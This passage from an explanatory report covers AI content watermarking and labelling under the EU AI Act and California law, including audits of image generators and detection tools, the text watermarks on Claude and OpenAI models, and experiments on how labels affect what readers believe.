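| Reliable | The detector can find the mark | Separate rates for false attributions and misses | Certainty about one disputed text |
| Robust | Others cannot erase or forge the mark | Detection rates after named changes and attacks | Resistance to every attacker |
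| Interoperable | Methods are comparable, work at scale and share information | A common way to find and query detectors | That different providers' scores mean the same |

In the Code, effectiveness has a third meaning, which is whether people understand the results. If a watermark preserved the quality of the text perfectly but its detector missed most short texts, it would be effective in Souverain's sense but not in Delbianco and colleagues' sense.

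### What outsiders cannot check

Even with agreed definitions, the public could not test the products. Nemecek and colleagues argue that this is the main failure of the present system, more than any weakness in watermarking itself. People outside the company have checked Claude's text for hidden characters, and their results were consistent with Anthropic's statement that there are none. But outsiders cannot measure the watermark's effect on quality, because no company has released matching outputs with and without it. They also cannot find out how strong the watermark is or how often the software leaves it out. Anthropic says it does not apply the watermark where only one wording is right, but outsiders do not know what share of Claude's code this leaves unmarked.

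Companies could fix much of this cheaply by publishing matched samples and their settings, and by offering detectors that give a score instead of a yes or no. Privacy is harder to verify. Anthropic says its watermark cannot identify a user, and the published method contains no identifying information. But a company that gave each customer a different key could trace a text to a customer by finding the key that fits, and no outside test could distinguish this from a single shared key. Nemecek and colleagues therefore want accredited auditors to inspect how companies manage their keys. They also want a shared test protocol and a common way to query detectors.

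They give the Code too little credit on the last point, because it sets a deadline for interoperable detectors. The authorities can also review signatories' test records, and may learn more from them than the public can. Neither measure gives a student or journalist an independent way to challenge a false positive, because the company that made the detector also sets its threshold.

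## Tests of deployed tools and experiments with readers

Anyone can download a picture from a company's generator and look for a mark, or try the company's detection tool, but outsiders cannot measure how strong its text watermark is. Researchers and journalists have run both kinds of test and found large gaps.

### Image generators before the laws applied

*Adoption of Watermarking Measures for AI-Generated content* (Rijsbosch, van Dijck and Kollnig, 2025) examined 50 widely used image generators before Article 50 applied. Ten came from companies that run their own model in their own app, such as OpenAI and Midjourney. Another 30 came from the top results in Google Search and Apple's App Store. Half of these named the outside model they used, and half offered a model under their own brand without saying whose it was. The last ten were on Hugging Face, a site where developers share models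 and small demo apps.

The researchers collected at least two pictures from each generator. One prompt was harmless ("A PhD student"), and the other asked for a deepfake of Donald Trump in a McDonald's or, if the generator refused, of a flood in Maastricht. They read the files' metadata, ran C2PA's checker and two publicly available watermark detectors, and searched each provider's documentation and any public code. They counted a generator as marking its output if they found a mark or the provider described one. They counted a visible label only if it was inside the picture.

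| Kind of generator | Number tested | With a mark | With a visible label |
|---|---|---|---|
| Own model in own app | 10 | 8 | 2 |
| Another company's model, named | 15 | 6 | 3 |
| Own brand, model not named | 15 | 3 | 4 |
| Hosted on Hugging Face | 10 | 2 | 0 |
| All | 50 | 19 (38%) | 9 (18%) |

These shares include generators that did not always mark or label their images. Five of the 19 generators with a mark put it in only some of their images. Twelve used metadata, seven of them without C2PA, and eight used a watermark. Google's Gemini was the only generator with both, but its metadata did not use C2PA, so none of the 50 had the two layers that the Code now requires. Five of the nine generators with visible labels let users remove them by ticking a box or paying for a subscription. The paper's abstract gives a lower figure of 8% for labels, apparently because it counts only the four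 generators that always added one.

Most of the providers that lagged behind were small companies that built an app on another company's model. Stability AI and Black Forest Labs, which made most of the models that the apps named, both supply watermarking code, but many apps that used their models had no detectable watermark. Only 3 of the 40 generators outside Hugging Face listed a provider in an EU country, which will make enforcement harder. Rijsbosch and colleagues suggest placing more of the duty on the few companies that develop the models. Article 50 does not do this, and signing the Code is voluntary for model developers.

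The audit probably missed some marks. The researchers could not find a watermark if the company had neither documented it nor released a detector for it. Some apps also had no download button, and saving the picture another way may have stripped its metadata. The results are also old. The audit found C2PA metadata but no watermark in ChatGPT's images. OpenAI added Google's SynthID watermark to them in May 2026, according to Rijo (2026), in *OpenAI text watermark detection drops to 17% after 25% of words change*.

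### Detection tools and the Code's signatories

After the laws took effect, the publication Indicator and the human rights group WITNESS looked for detection tools from thirteen companies and ran 243 tests. They chose companies with more than a million monthly users, California's threshold at the time. The companies included Google, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI, the music generator Suno and the avatar company HeyGen. Seven of the thirteen appeared to have no dedicated public tool. Only one of the other six had a tool that recognised all the images made by the company's own generator.

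The second result is more worrying because a detection tool's easiest task is recognising its own company's images. The tool could miss an image because the generator had not marked it or because the tool failed to read the mark, and in both cases the person checking gets no answer.

Indicator says the missing tools seem to breach current law. That was a fair reading of California's Act at the time, but the September rewrite lets a provider send users to a third party's tool. It was less clear whether the missing tools breached EU law. The explicit promise to offer a free tool is in the Code, which binds only companies that sign it, and systems already on the market had until December to comply with the marking duty.

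The European Commission counted 266 signatories on 18 November 2026, up from about 190 at the end of July. Of these, 103 had signed the section for providers and 219 the section for deployers, with some signing both. The provider section's signatories include Anthropic, Black Forest Labs, Google, Meta, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI, but also Lufthansa and the Barcelona Provincial Council. Companies that sell marking tools can sign it too, so not all 103 signatories provide important generators.

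Seven of Indicator's thirteen companies are missing from the provider section: Adobe, ElevenLabs, HeyGen, Midjourney, Suno, TikTok and xAI. These are not necessarily the seven without a detection tool. Runway and Stability AI are missing too. The nine include several of the best-known makers of synthetic images, video, voices and music. The Code's commitment to interoperable detectors by February 2027 will not cover their output unless they sign or join in voluntarily.

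Still, the list does not reliably show which companies mark their content. Adobe, Midjourney, Runway, Stability AI and xAI all had some kind of mark in the 2025 audit.

Enforcement has barely begun. The grace period for older systems ended on 2 December. Poland's AI enforcement office opened on 28 October and can inspect companies, order them to fix or stop using a system, and fine them. The Chinese news site 凤凰网 describes the office as the first national body of its kind in the EU (*欧盟AI法案内容标记义务12月2日生效，未标记最高罚全球营收3%*, 2026). The EU's common technical standards for marking were still in preparation when the deadline passed, according to the same report.

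### Claude's text watermark

Anthropic's watermark for its chatbot Claude drew far more public attention than any image mark. The company announced it in August 2026 for new models, then extended it to older ones. By early December, Anthropic's *How Claude marks AI-generated content* listed 19 models with text watermarks. On six of the older models, the watermark may be unreliable if a developer changes how randomly the model picks words.

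The watermark applies in every country and to every Claude product, including access through other companies' cloud services, and users cannot turn it off. Anthropic said it had no durable way to limit the watermark to one region. The Code exempts texts under 200 tokens and Article 50 exempts standard editing, but Anthropic watermarks all text from supported models.

Many users objected to the watermark in Claude's text. Daring Fireball's *Anthropic’s ‘Watermark’ Text Adulteration in Claude Is a Perversion of Writing* (2026) argued that a writing tool should not give up any clarity or quality to hide clues about where a text came from. Rands in Repose's *No way to opt out* (2026) accepted a watermark in code but called Anthropic's strategy "aggressively writer-hostile", because it could mark a person's own prose after Claude had edited it. The Next Web's *An AI-written article needs no label.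 Your proofread email gets one* (2026) quotes the investor Bill Gurley, who worried that Anthropic would become "judge, jury, and prosecutor" if no one else could read the mark.

The protest does not seem to have lost Anthropic many subscribers. Dozens of people on X said they had cancelled, and Business Insider spoke to four who had. Anthropic told the outlet that total cancellations had not risen, according to Subscription Insider's *Claude Users Cancel Paid Subscriptions Over New AI Watermark*. That is the company's own claim, but a few dozen posts would be weak evidence of a wider exodus anyway. Gizmodo's *Anthropic Explains Its Watermark System as Some Claude Users Loudly Revolt* notes that some of the users who left had a reason unrelated to quality, which was that they did not want clients or teachers to find out they had used AI.

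Kalina Bontcheva, who co-chaired the drafting of the Code, replied that watermarking harms quality only in very short texts, which is why the Code has a 200-token threshold. Her co-chair, Dino Pedreschi, agreed, according to *The EU AI Act Newsletter #109* (Uuk, 2026). The tests of the published method support their claim for prose, though one of the two models wrote slightly worse code with the watermark. But the threshold does little for Claude's users, since Anthropic watermarks short texts anyway.

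The complaint about editing is stronger, but how strong depends on the kind of editing. If Claude only corrects the grammar, nearly all the words are still the writer's and the watermark may be too weak to detect. If Claude translates an essay, it chooses every word, so the translation carries the full watermark even though the ideas are the writer's. Anthropic says that a detected mark shows only that Claude probably processed the text. In *Watermarks, Watermarks Everywhere, and not a Stop to Think?*, the law professor Edwards (2026) finds this approach reasonable. Article 50 neither requires nor forbids a mark on lightly edited text, and a system that marked only wholly synthetic text would be of little use. Edwards thinks the danger comes from people treating the mark as proof of authorship.

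A developer, Guillaume Meyer, soon released a tool that he says removes the watermark. Edwards argues that this does not put Anthropic in breach of Article 50, which requires robustness only as far as is feasible. Edwards also argues that Meyer has not broken the AI Act, because its marking duties fall on providers. Meyer might have broken Anthropic's terms of service, which forbid users from bypassing its protective measures.

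Anthropic offers the detection service it promised, but most people cannot use it. In August the company told Business Insider that it would release a free detection API (a way for other software to query the detector) so that anyone could check a text. In early December the detector was still in private preview. Regulators, police, journalists, fact-checkers, researchers, educational organisations, EU civil society groups and some business customers can apply. Restricting access in this way is consistent with the Code, but it leaves Gurley's objection largely unanswered. A school may be able to check a student's essay when the student cannot. Anyone can use Anthropic's free checker for files, but it reads only signed metadata.

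### OpenAI's more cautious version

OpenAI announced its own text watermark on 5 October 2026. Rijo reports that ChatGPT and OpenAI's coding tool Codex would apply it by default only in the EU, while developers anywhere could switch it on for some models. Only approved researchers and expert organisations can use the detector. In *Our approach to EU text provenance rules*, OpenAI calls text watermarking and detection early technologies with significant limitations.

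A regional rollout avoids imposing the mark on people the EU law was not meant to cover. But it also means a ChatGPT user in Canada could generate a false report about a flood in Germany that reaches German readers without a mark.

OpenAI also published some error rates, which Anthropic had not done by mid-August. At a target of 1% false alarms, OpenAI's detector found the watermark in about 80% of 200-token passages on psychology and 95% of 400-token passages. Detection was substantially worse on mathematics. The psychology results can't be fairly compared with the much lower rates of 39% and roughly 58% that Nemecek and colleagues measured for Google's public code on two small models, because OpenAI ran its own test and psychology leaves a lot of freedom in word choice.

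Editing lowers detection much more. According to Rijo, detection drops to 17% after someone changes a quarter of the words. Among 1,000 texts of 200 tokens, 100 of them marked, the detector would correctly flag 80 and wrongly flag 9 at OpenAI's rates. If everyone who used ChatGPT had changed a quarter of the words, and the 17% rate applies at this length, it would correctly flag only 17 and still wrongly flag 9, so about a third of a teacher's accusations would be false. Students who didn't edit their texts would be much more likely to be caught than those who did.

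### What social networks do with the marks

Marks in a file help most readers only if the app that shows the file turns them into a label. In October 2025, Washington Post journalists made a fake video with OpenAI's Sora and uploaded it to eight social apps (*We uploaded a fake video to 8 social apps. Only one told users it wasn't real*). Only YouTube told users the video wasn't real, and it put the notice in the video's description, where viewers had to look for it.

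One video is weak evidence of how often a network fails. Indicator's larger audit in 2025 found that social networks correctly labelled only about 30% of 516 test posts. None of these failures was illegal, because Article 50 places no labelling duty on platforms as such and California's platform rules don't start until January 2027. The two tests are best used as a baseline for measuring the effect of California's rules.

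Social networks can also wrongly label genuine statements as AI-generated, which can make people doubt them. The Next Web reports that in August 2026, X labelled the outgoing White House press secretary's resignation announcement "Made with AI", and that the label later disappeared.

### Do labels change what people believe?

Labels make people somewhat less likely to believe a misleading picture, but seem to do little to stop them from sharing it. *Labeling AI-generated media online* (Wittenberg, Epstein and colleagues, 2025) reports two survey experiments with 7,579 Americans. Participants saw a social media post with a misleading AI-generated image. The researchers randomly varied the label, with some labels saying how the image was made and others warning that it could mislead. Every label reduced belief in the post's claim, but labels that only said the image was AI-generated had little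 effect on whether people said they would engage with the post.

In *Labeling Synthetic Content*, Gamage and colleagues (2025) showed 911 people social media posts with one of ten label designs or no label. The labels made people more likely to think the content was AI-made, but people were about as willing to like, comment on or share labeled posts as unlabeled ones. The design of the label affected how much people trusted it.

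Walter Pasquarelli of the University of Cambridge, whom Uuk cites, points instead to evidence that engagement drops significantly once people know media is AI-generated. The disagreement may come partly from what researchers measure. Survey participants report what they would do with a post researchers asked them to look at. On a real network, people may scroll past the label without noticing it, or the network may show labelled posts to fewer people, and neither experiment can detect these effects.

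The EU's label for deployers, the letters "AI", indicates only that AI was used. It is closer to the labels in Wittenberg and colleagues' study that described how an image was made than to those that warned of harm. A warning that the event shown never happened would be a more direct way to stop a fake from spreading. But a company knows whether its own system made an image, while image generators and automatic labeling tools usually cannot determine whether a caption is false.

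### Honest content and persuasive text

Labels also lower trust in accurate content. Altay and Gilardi tested headlines on 4,976 people in the United States and Britain (*People are skeptical of headlines labeled as AI-generated, even if true or human-made*, 2024). An "AI-generated" label made people rate a headline as less accurate and made them less willing to share it, whether the headline was true or false and whether a person or a machine had written it. Labelling a headline "false" had about three times the effect. Participants assumed that AI had written the whole story without human supervision.

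This result supports the EU's exemption for text that an editor has reviewed, because a bare label on such text would lead readers to underestimate the human contribution. It also gives publishers a reason to claim the exemption whenever they can. It makes the writers' worry about Claude's watermark more reasonable too, at least if clients or publishers start to treat a detected watermark as a label.

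A label may have no effect on how readers respond to an argument. In *Labeling Messages as AI-Generated Does Not Reduce Their Persuasive Effects*, Gallegos and colleagues (2025) gave 1,601 Americans an AI-written message about a public policy, such as allowing colleges to pay student athletes. They told some participants that an AI had written it, others that a human expert had, and the rest nothing about who wrote it. The messages moved opinions by almost 10 percentage points on average. More than nine in ten participants who saw a label believed it, but the labels did not significantly affect how much the message changed opinions, how accurate participants thought it was or how willing they were to share it.

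These findings are compatible with Altay and Gilardi's. Readers have to take a fact in a headline on trust, so its source matters, but they can judge an argument for themselves. Gallegos and colleagues tested single messages on policies that few people feel strongly about, so their result may not extend to a long campaign or to invented facts.

Deepfake videos can also influence viewers who have been warned about them. In *The continued influence of AI-generated deepfake videos despite transparency warnings* (2026), Clark and Lewandowsky showed people a deepfake of someone confessing to a crime or other wrongdoing. Many participants relied on the confession when they judged the person's guilt, including some who believed the warning that the video was fake. The samples were small, with fewer than 300 people in each of three experiments, but the result matters for victims of deepfakes because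 a correctly labelled fake can still damage their reputations.

### Do unlabelled fakes gain credibility?

If people come to expect labels on AI-generated content, they may trust unlabeled content more. The best-known evidence concerns fact-checking warnings, not AI labels. In *The Implied Truth Effect* (2020), Pennycook, Bear and colleagues showed participants true and false news headlines. Without any warnings, participants said they would share 29.8% of the false headlines. When some of the false headlines carried warnings, participants said they would share 16.1% of those and 36.2% of the false headlines without warnings. They seem to have assumed that the unmarked headlines had been checked and found true.

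An AI label indicates how content was made, while a fact-check assesses whether it is true, so the size of the effect may differ. The effect could still occur because AI content often goes unlabeled. Most generators in the 2025 audit had no mark, the networks failed to label most of Indicator's test posts, and anyone can run an open-weight model without a watermark. The effect disappeared when Pennycook and colleagues also put a "verified" label on true headlines, because a missing label no longer suggested that a headline was true. California's rules for cameras could give some genuine photographs a comparable label from 2028, although a camera's signature does not show that the caption is accurate.
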